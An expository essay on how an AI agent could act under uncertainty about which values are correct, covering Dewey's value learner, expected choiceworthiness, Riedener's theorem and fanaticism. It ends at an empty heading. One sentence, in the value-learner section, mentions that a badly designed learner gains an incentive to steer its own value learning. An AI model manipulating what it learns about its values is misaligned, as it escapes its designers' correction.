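# How an agent should act when it is uncertain which values are correct

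## Agents that are uncertain which values are correct

Normative uncertainty is uncertainty about which values or norms are correct, as opposed to uncertainty about facts. Alice, in an example that MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) give in *Moral Uncertainty*, has £20. She can spend it on a restaurant meal or on four bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. She knows exactly what the money would do in either case, but not how much she owes to distant strangers, and so she doesn't know what she ought to do. Learning more about malaria won't help, and she still has to do something with the £20. (MacAskill and colleagues call this moral uncertainty, and keep "normative uncertainty" for a wider class that also takes in doubts about the theory of rational choice.)

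Catholic theologians argued about such cases in the seventeenth century. The Jansenists wanted people to avoid any action with even a small probability of being wrong. The Jesuits were more permissive and would allow an action if, for instance, the principle permitting it was at least as probable as the principle forbidding it. Philosophers returned to the question in the late twentieth century. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, they have studied it steadily since Ted Lockhart's book *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* (2000).

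An artificial agent that has to learn its values from evidence is in Alice's position until it finishes learning, which may never happen. It has several candidate *value functions*, each of which specifies what is good by giving every option a number or a rank. A moral theory can be a value function, and so can a reward function in machine learning. The agent also has a *credence* in each function, which is the probability it gives to that function being the correct one, and it has to act using only these functions and credences.

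### Dewey's value learner

Dewey (2011) gave an early formal description of such an agent in *Learning What to Value*. A reinforcement learning agent acts to maximize a reward signal. Dewey argued that maximizing expected reward isn't a human goal, so a very capable agent of this kind will often pursue goals that conflict with people's. Dewey proposed replacing it with a *value learner*, which can learn and maximize a utility function it doesn't know at the start, as long as its designers specify what counts as evidence about that function.

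The design resembles AIXI, an idealized reinforcement learner that Marcus Hutter defined. LessWrong's *Value Learning*, an encyclopedia entry on the discussion forum of that name, quotes the central passage: the agent gets "a pool of possible utility functions" in place of a single one, and a probability for each given the interaction history, which is the full record of the agent's actions and observations. Write $h$ for the history so far, $a$ for an action the agent might take now, and $h'$ for a complete history running to the end of the period the agent cares about. In slightly simplified notation, the agent chooses

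$$a^{*}=\arg\max_{a}\ \sum_{h'} P(h'\mid h,a)\ \sum_{U} P(U\mid h')\,U(h')$$

The agent first scores each possible future $h'$. Each utility function $U$ in the pool assigns $h'$ a number, which the agent multiplies by the probability that $U$ is the correct function, given everything that happens in $h'$. The sum of these products over the pool is the score of $h'$. For each action, the agent then weights the score of every possible future by how likely the action makes that future, and adds up the results. It takes the action with the largest total.

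The probability of each utility function depends on $h'$, the whole future, not just on what the agent has seen so far. The LessWrong post *value learners and wireheading* illustrates this with a drone that delivers sandwiches. To behave sensibly, the drone has to evaluate an action by the utility function it will have after taking it. The designers' choice of $P(U\mid h')$ therefore determines which events count as learning. A bad choice can give an agent an incentive to steer its own learning, which Armstrong (2015) analyzes in *Motivated Value Selection*.

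The inner sum is itself a function of $h'$. If someone computed it for every possible history and gave the agent the resulting table as its only utility function, the agent's behavior wouldn't change. So a value learner is still an ordinary expected-utility maximizer. The learning comes from how the table's entries depend on evidence. If $P(U\mid h')$ were the same for every history, the agent would act from the start as though it were certain of one blended utility function.

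Researchers are still working out the formal details of agents that assign utilities to whole histories. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI to a wider class of utility functions. Some of the agent's hypotheses predict only the beginning of a history. One can interpret the missing remainder as a chance that the agent dies, or as something about which the agent is totally ignorant. Wyeth and Hutter think the second interpretation is as natural as the first, and they investigate how it affects the calculation of expected utility.

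The idea also appears in less idealized settings. *Accounting for Context* (2026), a paper on aligning an AI agent's utility function, combines moral theories by credence, though each credence represents the share of people in a group who favor the theory. In its January 2026 guidance for its Claude models, Anthropic encourages "calibrated uncertainty across ethical and metaethical positions" and lets the model judge how to handle that uncertainty, with no formula.

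Dewey's formula assumes that numbers from different utility functions are comparable, because its inner sum adds them together. Suppose the pool has two functions, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and only two futures are possible. The first function gives 1 to future $x$ and 0 to future $y$. The second gives 0 to $x$ and 1 to $y$. The scores are 0.6 for $x$ and 0.4 for $y$, so the agent chooses $x$. If the second function gave $y$ a 2 instead of a 1, it would still rank $y$ above $x$, but the scores would be 0.6 and 0.8. The agent would then choose $y$, even though it had no new evidence and both functions ranked the futures as before. The formula only makes sense if somebody has already put every function in the pool on a shared scale, and it doesn't include a method for doing so. *Accounting for Context* also mostly sets aside the question of where the exact numbers come from.

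### Uncertainty about facts and uncertainty about values

The outer sum in Dewey's formula covers uncertainty about facts, namely which history will follow from an action, and the inner sum covers uncertainty about values. Both are probability-weighted averages, so they are easy to mistake for the same operation.

In Frank Jackson's example, a physician named Jill is uncertain only about facts. Her patient has a minor skin complaint. Drug A will very likely relieve it without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but Jill can't tell which is which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy assigns a utility of −100 to death, 90 to relief and 100 to a full cure. B and C then each have an expected utility of 0, and A has 90. Jill ought to prescribe A, even though she is certain that one of the other two drugs would be better. The example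 uses only one utility function, and if all its numbers were multiplied by ten and then increased by five, A would still have by far the highest expected utility.

In a companion case from MacAskill and colleagues, a doctor named Susan knows all the facts. She has one vial of a drug and two dying patients, a human named Anne and a chimpanzee named Charlotte. Susan is sure that she should add up welfare, but she thinks it equally likely that a chimpanzee's welfare counts for nothing and that it counts as much as a human's.

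| Option | Anne's welfare | Charlotte's welfare | Total if only humans count | Total if both count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to Anne | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Split the drug | 49 | 49 | 49 | 98 |
| All to Charlotte | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The last two columns give the *choiceworthiness* of each option, meaning how strongly a value function supports it. Splitting the drug is slightly wrong on both views, and each of the other options is extremely wrong on one of them. Most people would think Susan reckless not to split. Splitting also has the highest credence-weighted average, or *expected choiceworthiness*, at 73.5 compared with 50 for each of the other options.

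That average works because both columns use the same unit, a unit of human welfare. Multiplying the humans-only column by 100 changes nothing from the humans-only point of view, but the averages become 2,525 for giving everything to Anne and 2,499 for splitting, so Anne gets the whole vial. Rescaling like this couldn't have changed the answer for Jill, because all the numbers came from her one utility function.

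Some philosophers deny that Susan's uncertainty should affect her choice. Weatherson, Harman and Hedden hold, with variations, that what an agent ought to do depends on the true moral principles and on her beliefs about the facts, but not on her beliefs about morality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this position externalism. Weatherson objects that a person who hedges between moral views cares about rightness as such, which he considers a kind of fetish, when she should care about the people and things that matter. Harman argues that if moral beliefs changed what one ought to do, moral ignorance would be an excuse, and she thinks it isn't one.

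In reply to the first complaint, MacAskill and colleagues say that a good person cares about both. They also describe a diner, Jane, who would enjoy foie gras and vegetarian risotto equally. Jane thinks that animal welfare probably has no moral value, but she isn't sure. The risotto is no worse on the view she favors and better on the other. Jane would seem to be making some sort of mistake if she ordered the foie gras, but externalists have trouble saying what the mistake is if animal welfare in fact has no value. Externalism is also hard to use, because an agent that doesn't know the true principles can't follow an instruction to act on them, and its designers don't know them either.

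### What the numbers carry

Whether two value functions can meaningfully be added depends on what their numbers represent. An *ordinal* value function only ranks options, so any other numbers in the same order would do equally well. Averages of such numbers are therefore meaningless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows this with two gambles, each an even chance between two prizes. The prizes in the first have ordinal utilities of 2 and 4, which average 3, and those in the second have 0 and 5, which average 2.5. Raising the 5 to 10 keeps all four prizes in the same order but gives the second gamble the higher average.

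A *cardinal* value function, which MacAskill and colleagues call an interval scale, also represents the relative sizes of the differences in value. The usual way to construct one is with lotteries. Suppose someone would rather holiday in Cardiff than in Bangkok, and in Bangkok than in Amsterdam. We offer this person a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and adjust the odds until the lottery is exactly as attractive to them as a sure trip to Bangkok. If this happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, and the person values lotteries by their expected utility, then Bangkok's value is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff could then get the values 0, 0.75 and 1, or equally 1, 4 and 5, because 4 is also three quarters of the way from 1 to 5.

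The second set of numbers is four times the first, plus one. In general, two sets of numbers $V$ and $V'$ represent the same cardinal value function exactly when

$$V' = aV + b, \qquad a>0,$$

which is a *positive affine transformation*. The zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary, and the ratios between differences are not. Some theories might carry more information than this, such as a zero point that means something. Others carry less, and leave some pairs of options unranked.

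Preferences over lotteries can't put two people on a common scale. Two travelers might have the same preferences over every possible lottery on the three cities, even though one longs to visit Cardiff and the other just dislikes it less than the other two. Lotteries can't put two moral theories on a common scale either, because each theory's unit is arbitrary.

Social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences or welfare into a collective judgment, has precise terms for the comparisons that could fill the gap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* defines them for individuals' welfare, but they also apply to value functions. A *unit comparison* is about differences, such as the claim that moving from $y$ to $x$ gains twice as much under one function as moving from $w$ to $z$ gains under another. A *level comparison* is about positions,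 such as the claim that $x$ under one function is at least as good as $y$ under another. If units are comparable and levels are not, one may rewrite each function $V_i$ as $aV_i+b_i$, where the multiplier $a$ is the same for all functions and each has its own constant $b_i$.

A credence-weighted sum needs comparable units and doesn't need comparable levels. With credences $p_i$ that add up to 1,

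$$\sum_i p_i\,(aV_i(x)+b_i)\;=\;a\sum_i p_iV_i(x)+\sum_i p_ib_i .$$

The last term is the same for every option $x$, so it can't affect which option comes first, and neither can a shared positive multiplier $a$. But if each function has its own multiplier $a_i$, the effective weight on $V_i$ becomes $p_ia_i$. Doubling a function's numbers has the same effect as doubling its weight in the sum, so an arbitrary choice of unit can override the credences.

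A rule that picks the option with the best worst score needs comparable levels instead. In Susan's case, the worst scores are 50 for giving everything to Anne, 49 for splitting and 0 for giving everything to Charlotte, so the rule favors Anne. Adding 50 to every number in the humans-only column changes the worst scores to 50, 98 and 50, so the rule then favors splitting, even though all three averages rise by the same amount, 25.

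Writers on moral uncertainty mostly use *intertheoretic comparisons* to mean comparisons of units, which are claims that a difference in value under one value function is larger than, smaller than or equal to a difference under another. They disagree about whether such claims are ever true.

### A health budget

The trade-off between present and future people is a common source of normative uncertainty. MacAskill and colleagues mention a government that knows a carbon tax would make people worse off now and better off later, and doesn't know how to weigh the two groups. A health budget raises the same difficulty. Imagine an agent that must choose among treating people who are sick now (A), a mix of treatment and prevention (B), and prevention that mainly benefits people not yet born (C). It knows what each option would achieve. It has credence in three value functions:

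| Value function | Credence | A: treat the sick now | B: a mix | C: prevention for future people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1: the worst off now come first | 0.45 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| T2: total healthy years | 0.35 | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| T3: future people count equally | 0.20 | 0 | 2 | 30 |

Each row is cardinal. On T1, going from B to C loses four times as much value as going from A to B. On both T2 and T3, C is best and A is worst, but the mix is six tenths of the way from A to C on T2 and only one fifteenth of the way on T3. These proportions stay the same under any positive affine transformation.

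The 30 in the bottom row depends on the choice of units. Dividing that row by three gives 0, 0.67 and 10, which is the same value function in different units. The table doesn't show whether three times as much is really at stake in this choice under T3 as under T2, or whether someone happened to write it down that way. Reasonable rules will give different answers about what the agent should do.

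## Maximizing expected choiceworthiness

The rule that philosophers often treat as the default is to choose the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness. If the agent has credence $p_i$ in value function $V_i$, the score of an option $x$ is

$$EC(x)=\sum_i p_i V_i(x).$$

For the health budget, this gives

$$\begin{aligned}
EC(A)&=0.45\times 10+0.35\times 0+0.20\times 0=4.5\\
EC(B)&=0.45\times 8+0.35\times 6+0.20\times 2=6.1\\
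EC(C)&=0.45\times 0+0.35\times 10+0.20\times 30=9.5
\end{aligned}$$

The agent chooses C and spends everything on prevention, even though C is the worst option on T1, the function it finds most credible. T3 contributes 6 of C's 9.5 points with a credence of only 0.20. Such a large influence from a function with low credence becomes a serious objection to the rule when the credences are much smaller and the numbers much larger. The result also depends on T3's units. If we divide T3's row by three, C scores 5.5 and B wins with 5.8. The two options tie when the row is scaled so that C's value on T3 falls from 30 to about 11.8.

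*Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* (MacAskill and Ord 2018) defends the rule only for cases where every value function is cardinal and differences in value are comparable across functions. In other cases the agent needs a different rule.

### Do moral stakes count like factual ones?

The main argument for the rule is an analogy with uncertainty about facts. Jill avoids drugs B and C because a death would be so much worse than an incomplete cure. Susan seems to have the same kind of reason to split her vial, since either of her other options might be a grave mistake. This reasoning rests on what MacAskill and Ord call *comparativism*, the view that an agent should consider both how likely each theory is and how much is at stake according to it.

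The analogy supports comparativism better than it supports this particular rule. Suppose that Susan replaced every number in her table with its square root before averaging. Large values would then count for less, which would make her averse to risk about values. She would still split the drug, with a score of 8.4 against 7.1 for giving it all to Anne and 5 for giving it all to Charlotte. But in the health budget the same change gives A 1.42, B 2.41 and C 2.20, so the mix wins. Stakes count on both rules, and intuitions about Susan can't settle which is better. (The square-root rule also needs a zero point that all the functions share.)

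If uncertainty about values is exactly analogous to uncertainty about facts, the right attitude to risk is the same for both. Someone who thinks that rational people maximize expected utility will then conclude that they should also maximize expected choiceworthiness. But some decision theorists, such as Lara Buchak, defend aversion to risk about facts, so they could accept the analogy and still reject maximizing expected choiceworthiness.

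The analogy also seems inexact. In ordinary decision theory, the unknown state of the world helps determine what happens, as when rain makes the hiker wet. Which value function is correct affects only how good the outcome is. State-dependent utility theory allows the value of an outcome to depend on the state in which it occurs, and Riedener uses it in *Uncertain Values* (2021). In *Decision Under Normative Uncertainty* (2021), Dietrich and Jabarian doubt that this is enough, because they think that treating values as one more unknown state goes beyond even the standard state-dependent theory and undermines the separation between beliefs and values on which decision theory rests.

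Makins, in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, attributes several of the rule's problems, including the problem of comparing theories, to the source of its numbers. The usual method uses the value a theory assigns to an option. Makins would instead use how much the agent desires the option, supposing that the theory is true. These desires all belong to one agent, so it's easier to see how they could share a scale. But the numbers then depend partly on the agent. Someone who wouldn't care much about animals even on the supposition that they matter would give animal suffering a low number, which seems to reflect a fault in the person rather than what is at stake.

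### Riedener's theorem

Riedener argues for the rule without relying on the analogy. The argument uses a representation theorem, a proof that any ranking that meets certain conditions can be expressed in a certain mathematical form. Riedener applies it only to theories about which outcomes are better than others, and is doubtful about extending it to theories of duties and rights.

The theorem involves two kinds of ranking. Each value function ranks lotteries over outcomes, and the *overall ranking* orders options given the agent's uncertainty about both facts and values. Riedener defines the overall ranking on lotteries over pairs $(i,x)$, where $(i,x)$ means that value function $i$ is correct and outcome $x$ happens. For example, if two value functions are equally likely to be correct, and either an animal or a person will suffer, with equal probability, then each of the four pairs has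 a probability of 1/4.

Some of these lotteries are strange, such as one that benefits an animal if one value function is correct and a person if another is. Riedener imagines a demon who knows which value function is correct and builds a button that does this. Other lotteries differ in the probabilities they assign to the value functions, so nobody could face a choice between them. The theorem requires the overall ranking to cover all of these lotteries, and Riedener thinks it's plausible that some really are better than others.

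The first premises are the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, which both the overall ranking and every value function have to satisfy:

- *Transitivity*: if $a$ is at least as good as $b$, and $b$ is at least as good as $c$, then $a$ is at least as good as $c$.
- *Completeness*: of any two lotteries, at least one is at least as good as the other.
- *Independence*: if $a$ is better than $b$, then a lottery that gives $a$ with some probability and otherwise $c$ is better than one that gives $b$ with the same probability and otherwise $c$.
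- *Continuity*: if $a$ is better than $b$ and $b$ is better than $c$, then some mixture of $a$ and $c$ is better than $b$, and some other mixture of them is worse than $b$.

The remaining premise, the *Pareto Condition*, connects the overall ranking to the value functions. It applies to two lotteries that give each value function the same probability. If the lotteries are equally good according to every value function with nonzero probability, they are equally good overall. If one lottery is at least as good according to every such function and better according to at least one, it is better overall. This condition explains why Jane should order the risotto.

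When all the premises hold, there is a set of numbers $u(i,x)$ such that lottery $a$ is at least as good overall as lottery $b$ exactly when

$$\sum_{i,x}a(i,x)\,u(i,x)\;\ge\;\sum_{i,x}b(i,x)\,u(i,x),$$

where $a(i,x)$ is the probability of the pair $(i,x)$ in lottery $a$. For each $i$, the numbers $u(i,x)$ also represent value function $i$'s own ranking in the same way. The only freedom left is to apply one positive affine transformation to all the numbers at once, so every function is now on the same scale.

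The proof starts from a result of von Neumann and Morgenstern: any ranking of lotteries that satisfies their axioms orders them by the average of some set of numbers. Applying this result to the overall ranking, with each pair treated as an ordinary outcome, gives the numbers $u(i,x)$. Applying it to each value function separately gives another set, $u_i(x)$. Nothing yet connects the two sets, and $u(i,x)$ could even be $-u_i(x)$. But the lotteries in which function $i$ is certain to be correct correspond one for one to the lotteries over outcomes, and the Pareto Condition requires the overall ranking to order them exactly as function $i$ does. With $i$ fixed, the numbers $u(i,x)$ therefore also represent function $i$'s ranking, so they can differ from $u_i(x)$ only in unit and zero point.

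To get from here to the rule, write $a(i,x)=p_i\,a_i(x)$, where $a_i(x)$ is the probability of outcome $x$ if function $i$ is correct. The sum becomes

$$\sum_i p_i\Big(\sum_x a_i(x)\,u(i,x)\Big).$$

This is expected choiceworthiness if the part in brackets is the option's choiceworthiness on function $i$. Riedener makes this true by defining two differences in value as equal when they count equally in the ranking of lotteries, whether the differences belong to one function or to two. He thinks that such comparisons have no settled meaning until somebody chooses one, so he doesn't claim to have discovered what people mean by them.

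Andrew Sepielli has objected that a definition like this assumes the rule it should help to justify. Riedener replies that the definition adds little to the axioms. If the axioms and the Pareto Condition hold, the overall ranking must be a weighted sum of the value functions. The definition only rules out giving some functions extra weight beyond their credence.

That reply is right about the form of the rule, but it does not determine the scale. In the health budget, C ranks first with the numbers in the table, B ranks first if we divide T3's row by three, and A ranks first if we instead triple T1's row (13.5 for A, 13.3 for B and 9.5 for C). All three rankings satisfy every premise of the theorem, so although it excludes many rules for combining the value functions, it does not exclude any of the options here. Riedener needs a separate account of what makes one scale correct, and his is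 constructivist.

### Which premise would a critic reject?

Completeness is the easiest axiom to challenge, and Riedener agrees that it's the least plausible. Perhaps neither the life of a successful musician nor that of a successful lawyer is better than the other. If they were exactly equal in value, one more good concert would make the musician's life better than the lawyer's, and it doesn't seem to. The same may be true across value functions, for instance when one values only beauty and another only welfare.

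A more general version of Riedener's theorem does without completeness. It replaces the single function $u$ with a set of functions, and an option is at least as good as another only if its average is at least as high on every function in the set. Suppose that in the health budget example the right number for C on T3 could be anything from 10 to 30. B and C both have higher averages than A throughout that range. But B's average is higher than C's at one end and lower at the other, so neither is at least as good as the other, and the averages don't settle the choice between them.

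Giving up independence does much more damage to the rule, because this axiom excludes aversion to risk about values. Riedener gives an example with two equally likely value functions. Option $x$ is worth 0 on the first and 31 on the second, while option $y$ is worth 30 on the first and 0 on the second. Under a rule that averages the square roots of each function's expected value, $x$ scores 2.8 and $y$ scores 2.7. Tossing a coin between them has an expected value of 15 on the first function and 15.5 on the second, so it scores 3.9 and beats both. This violates independence, which implies that if $x$ is better than $y$, $x$ is also better than an even chance of $x$ or $y$.

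Riedener finds it compelling that replacing part of a lottery with something worse can't improve the lottery. Someone who is averse to risk can answer that tossing the coin is a good idea because it guarantees about half of the value possible under each value function. Riedener admits that examples like this can count against independence as easily as for it.

The Pareto Condition looks safer. Its best-known critics, Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve, object to applying it to people's welfare. Suppose two people can each have 20 units of welfare, or a coin toss can decide which of them gets 31 and which gets 10. The coin toss gives each person a higher expected welfare, 20.5, but someone who cares about equality may still prefer the sure 20 for both, because the coin toss is certain to end unequally. Riedener sees no plausible parallel for value functions, and it's hard to think of one, since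 an outcome can't be unfair to a value function. The proof also assumes the Pareto Condition only for cases in which one function is certain, and the rest of the condition then follows from the axioms. A critic who rejects the condition only for uncertain agents therefore has to reject an axiom too.

The condition excludes the rule of following whichever value function has the highest credence, because an agent following that rule is indifferent between two options whenever its favorite function ranks them equally, even if another function doesn't. Letting the other functions break ties might repair the rule, but Riedener's article *An axiomatic approach to axiological uncertainty* (2020) shows that the repaired rule violates continuity. Suppose that on the favorite function $a$ and $b$ are equally good and $c$ is worse, while on the other function $a$ is better than $b$, and $b$ and $c$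 are equally good. The repaired rule ranks $a$ first, $b$ second and $c$ third. By continuity, a lottery between $a$ and $c$ should be better than $b$ if the chance of $a$ is high enough. But on the favorite function any chance of $c$ makes the lottery worse than $b$, so the agent always prefers $b$.

A more general difficulty is that some value functions violate the axioms. A function might rank any gain in well-being above every gain in beauty, which violates continuity, or treat avoiding risk as important for its own sake, which can violate independence. (One can often restore independence by describing outcomes more finely, for example by treating "she lost after a fair chance" and "she lost with no chance" as different outcomes.) An agent certain of a value function that violates the axioms should presumably rank its options as that function does, and so violate them too. Riedener therefore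 limits the theorem to uncertainty among functions that satisfy the axioms, and concedes that merely doubting the axioms is enough to make them false as general requirements on decisions. The theorem doesn't cover an agent with even a little credence in a risk-averse value function, who still needs to know what maximizing expected value means in that case.

### Averaging over facts and values

Dietrich and Jabarian show that "expected value" is ambiguous when an agent is uncertain about both facts and values and considers a risk-averse value function. They call a value function *of vNM type* if its value for a gamble is always the probability-weighted average of its values for the outcomes. A risk-averse function gives some gambles a value below that average. The agent can apply such a function before or after it resolves either kind of uncertainty, and the order affects the answer.

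Their example has two value functions, each with a credence of 1/2. Both are risk-averse and assign a value of 1 to an even chance of 4 or 0, although the average is 2. In a medical version of the example, a *disputed* treatment has a certain result, which is worth 4 on one function and 0 on the other. An *unreliable* treatment works half the time, and both functions assign 4 to success and 0 to failure. Each treatment offers an even chance of achieving 4 or 0, but the uncertainty is entirely about values for the disputed treatment and entirely about facts for the unreliable one.

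In the table, $a(x)$ is the probability of outcome $x$ under option $a$. The option's *value prospect*, $\pi_a$, gives the agent's probability of achieving each amount of value when it pools both kinds of uncertainty. The value prospect of a single known outcome $x$ is $\pi_x$.

| Form | Score of option $a$ | Disputed treatment | Unreliable treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (a hybrid) | $\sum_i p_iV_i(a)$ | 2 | 1 |
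| Ex-post | $\sum_{i,x}p_i\,a(x)V_i(x)$ | 2 | 2 |
| Ex-ante | $\sum_i p_iV_i(\pi_a)$ | 1 | 1 |
| Reverse (a hybrid) | $\sum_{i,x}p_i\,a(x)V_i(\pi_x)$ | 1 | 2 |

In the standard form, which writers on moral uncertainty usually have in mind, each function evaluates the option with its factual risks included, and the agent then averages across functions. Only the unreliable treatment loses a point for risk. In the ex-post form, the functions evaluate only final outcomes, so neither treatment loses a point for risk. In the ex-ante form, each function evaluates the whole pooled gamble, and both treatments lose one. The reverse form penalizes only the risk that comes from uncertainty about values.

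The standard form fits badly with the main argument for the rule. If uncertainty about values should work like uncertainty about facts, an agent that is sure risk aversion is correct shouldn't be cautious about one kind of uncertainty and indifferent to the other. Only the ex-post and ex-ante forms evaluate the two treatments alike. The ex-post and reverse forms have a different fault. An agent certain of one of these risk-averse functions would still give the unreliable treatment a score of 2, overruling the only function it believed in.

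That leaves the ex-ante form as the best of the four for someone who takes the analogy seriously. But it requires more information than the standard form, which needs only comparable units. The ex-ante form also needs comparable levels, because it pools amounts of value from different functions in one gamble. For example, adding 4 to all the second function's numbers would make the disputed treatment worth 4 on both functions, and its risk would disappear. Dietrich and Jabarian don't choose among the four forms, and they point out that all four are special cases of a larger family, with one member for every way of specifying which information the agent resolves before it applies the value functions.

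They prove that all the forms give every option the same score if and only if the agent is certain that value is of vNM type, meaning it has zero credence in every function that isn't. If each function takes averages, the agent is averaging averages, so the order makes no difference. Conversely, suppose the agent has credence $p$ in a function that gives some gamble a 1 when the average over its outcomes is 2. Two forms that differ only in whether the agent resolves the gamble before applying that function will then give scores that differ by $p$. A small credence in risk aversion therefore produces only a small disagreement, but it can still change the choice when two options have close scores.

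How often the condition holds depends on what value numbers measure, and Dietrich and Jabarian disagree with Riedener about that. One risk-averse function that fits the example averages the square roots of the possible values and then squares the result, so an even chance of 4 or 0 gets $(\tfrac12\times 2+\tfrac12\times 0)^2=1$. This function ranks gambles by their average square root, so its ranking satisfies all four axioms. By Riedener's definition, the true values of the outcomes are then the square roots, 2 and 0, which makes the function vNM type. The same is true of every function that satisfies the axioms, so the four forms always agree. Dietrich and Jabarian think that 4 and 0 could be the true values. They side with the economist Amartya Sen, who argued against John Harsanyi that numbers derived from choices between lotteries needn't measure how good things are.

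The disagreement can change which option is selected. Suppose the numbers in the health budget are true values in Dietrich and Jabarian's sense, and T1, T2 and T3 are all risk-averse in the square-root way. The standard form still selects C, with a score of 9.5. The ex-ante form ranks the options by their average square roots, which are 1.42 for A, 2.41 for B and 2.20 for C, so it selects B.

### Côté's impossibility argument

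Côté (2023), in *There Is No Such Thing as Expected Moral Choice-Worthiness*, argues that the rule has nothing to maximize, because expected moral choiceworthiness is undefined on "reasonable and extremely minimal" definitions of a moral theory. Côté also concludes that any theory of how to decide under moral uncertainty must produce pathological results. A correction in November 2023 replaced the abstract but left the argument unchanged. The paper doesn't seem to have drawn a published reply.

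Côté's result would cast doubt on whether a list of functions, each with a credence, can represent what people are uncertain about when they are uncertain about morality. An agent whose designers have given it such a list could still compute a weighted sum. Riedener's theorem is mathematical, so Côté's result can't contradict it. If both are sound, moral theories on Côté's definitions must either fail one of Riedener's premises or fall outside the theorem's framework, which allows only finitely many theories and outcomes. If the wider conclusion is correct, switching to a different rule won't help, because the other rules have pathologies too.

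## When one value function controls the decision

Suppose the agent with the health budget loses most of its confidence in T3, the value function on which future people count equally. Suppose also that T3 now puts a far higher value on prevention than it did in the original example:

| Value function | Credence | A: treat the sick now | B: a mix | C: prevention for future people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
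| T1: the worst off now come first | 0.45 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| T2: total healthy years | 0.54 | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| T3: future people count equally | 0.01 | 0 | 2 | 3,000 |
| Expected choiceworthiness | | 4.5 | 6.86 | 35.4 |

The agent chooses C by a wide margin, and 30 of C's 35.4 points come from T3, which the agent is 99% sure is wrong. If we remove T3 and scale the other two credences to add up to 1, B wins with 6.9, against 5.5 for C and 4.5 for A. Philosophers call this problem *fanaticism*, in which a value function with very low credence determines the choice because the stakes it assigns are enormous.

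Lowering the credence in T3 helps less than one might expect. Suppose the other functions together favor B over C by an average of $D$, while T3 has credence $\varepsilon$ and favors C over B by $\Delta$. T3 gets its way whenever

$$\varepsilon\,\Delta>(1-\varepsilon)\,D.$$

Here $D$ is about 1.45 and $\Delta$ is 2,998, so the agent keeps choosing C until its credence in T3 falls to about one in 2,000. If the 3,000 were 3 million, the agent would keep choosing C until that credence fell to about one in 2 million. For any credence in T3 above zero, replacing the 3,000 with a large enough finite number would make the agent choose C.

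### Infinite stakes

Some moral theories seem to require infinite values. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie that does someone mild harm. He has 99% credence in utilitarianism, which gives the lie a value of 9.99, and 1% in an absolutist theory that forbids lying whatever the consequences. It seems obvious that Doug should lie. But if a forbidden act has a value of minus infinity, the expected choiceworthiness of lying is also minus infinity, however small his credence in the absolutist theory, as long as it is above zero.

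A real agent wouldn't get even this bad advice from the rule, because it should also have a little credence in a theory on which letting the ten people die is absolutely wrong, and a little in theories on which each option is infinitely right. The sum of plus infinity and minus infinity is undefined, so the rule can't rank the options. Doug can't avoid this problem by setting his credence in absolutism to zero, because on the standard understanding of credences he would then be certain that no evidence could change his mind.

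MacAskill and colleagues suggest two ways to make the problem less severe. Absolutism might be merely ordinal, so that it ranks lying below the alternatives without making it worse by any particular amount. Or Doug might be unsure how to put the two theories on one scale. They might agree about how much a life matters, in which case lying is infinitely worse on absolutism, or about how bad lying is, in which case saving a life is infinitely more important on utilitarianism. On their figures, Doug should lie if his credence in the version of utilitarianism with infinitely important lives is at least 1/99 of his credence in absolutism. That is the right answer, but for a strange reason, since hypotheses with infinite stakes still determine the decision and one of them now happens to favor saving lives.

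### Rules that resist fanaticism

Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, define the problem formally. They treat value functions as voters, weighted by credence, and assume that the functions already share a unit and a zero point. A group of functions is *dominant* if the rule ranks the options the same way using only that group as it does using all the functions, but ranks them differently using only the others. For $k$ between 0 and 0.5, a rule is *k-fanatical* if, for any options and initial functions, one can add a dominant group with a total credence of at most $k$. A rule that is k-fanatical for every $k$ in this range, however small, is *Pascalian*.

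| Rule | How it scores an option | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Expected choiceworthiness | Credence-weighted mean | Pascalian |
| Maximin | Lowest value on any function | Pascalian |
| k-trimmed mean | Mean after dropping the highest and lowest values, up to a credence of $k$ at each end | Fanatical only above $k$ |
| Highest median | Credence-weighted median | Not k-fanatical for any $k$ |

In one example, a firefighting robot has time to enter only one of two rooms. The first contains a collapsed person. The second contains either four people or nobody, with equal probability. Utilitarianism, with a credence of 0.99, assigns −2 to entering the first room and −1 to entering the second. A deontological theory, with a credence of 0.01, assigns −1,000 to the first and −10,000 to the second. The credence-weighted averages are −11.98 for the first room and −100.99 for the second, so a robot that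 uses the average enters the first. With the median or 10% trimming, it enters the second.

In the health budget, 10% trimming removes T3's values for B and C, and B wins. But the cutoff is abrupt. Raising the credence in T3 from 0.10 to 0.11 restores its full value of 3,000 for C, which adds 330 points to C.

Szabo and colleagues acknowledge a different drawback of the median. Once a value function has more than half the credence, the others have no effect on the decision, no matter how much is at stake on them. T2 has a credence of 0.54, so the median selects C, and T1's credence of 0.45 makes no difference. The rule also does badly in the case of Susan, who has one vial of a drug for a human and a chimpanzee. If her credence that only humans count rises from 0.50 to 0.51, she stops splitting the drug and gives it all to the human, for one extra unit of welfare. Szabo and colleagues suggest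 moderate trimming as a compromise.

The result for the median is also weaker than it sounds. A rule is k-fanatical only if a low-credence group can take over *every* initial collection of functions, so one collection that can't be taken over is enough to show that the rule isn't k-fanatical. A low-credence function can still sometimes control the median with moderate numbers, though not with extreme ones. Suppose that two functions have a credence of 0.495 each. One gives 10 to option $x$ and 0 to $y$, and the other gives 0 to $x$ and 12 to $y$. A third function, with a credence of 0.01, gives 6 to $x$ and 5 to $y$. The third function's numbers are the medians, so $x$ wins, even though expected choiceworthiness favors $y$ by 5.99 to 5.01.

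### Bounding values

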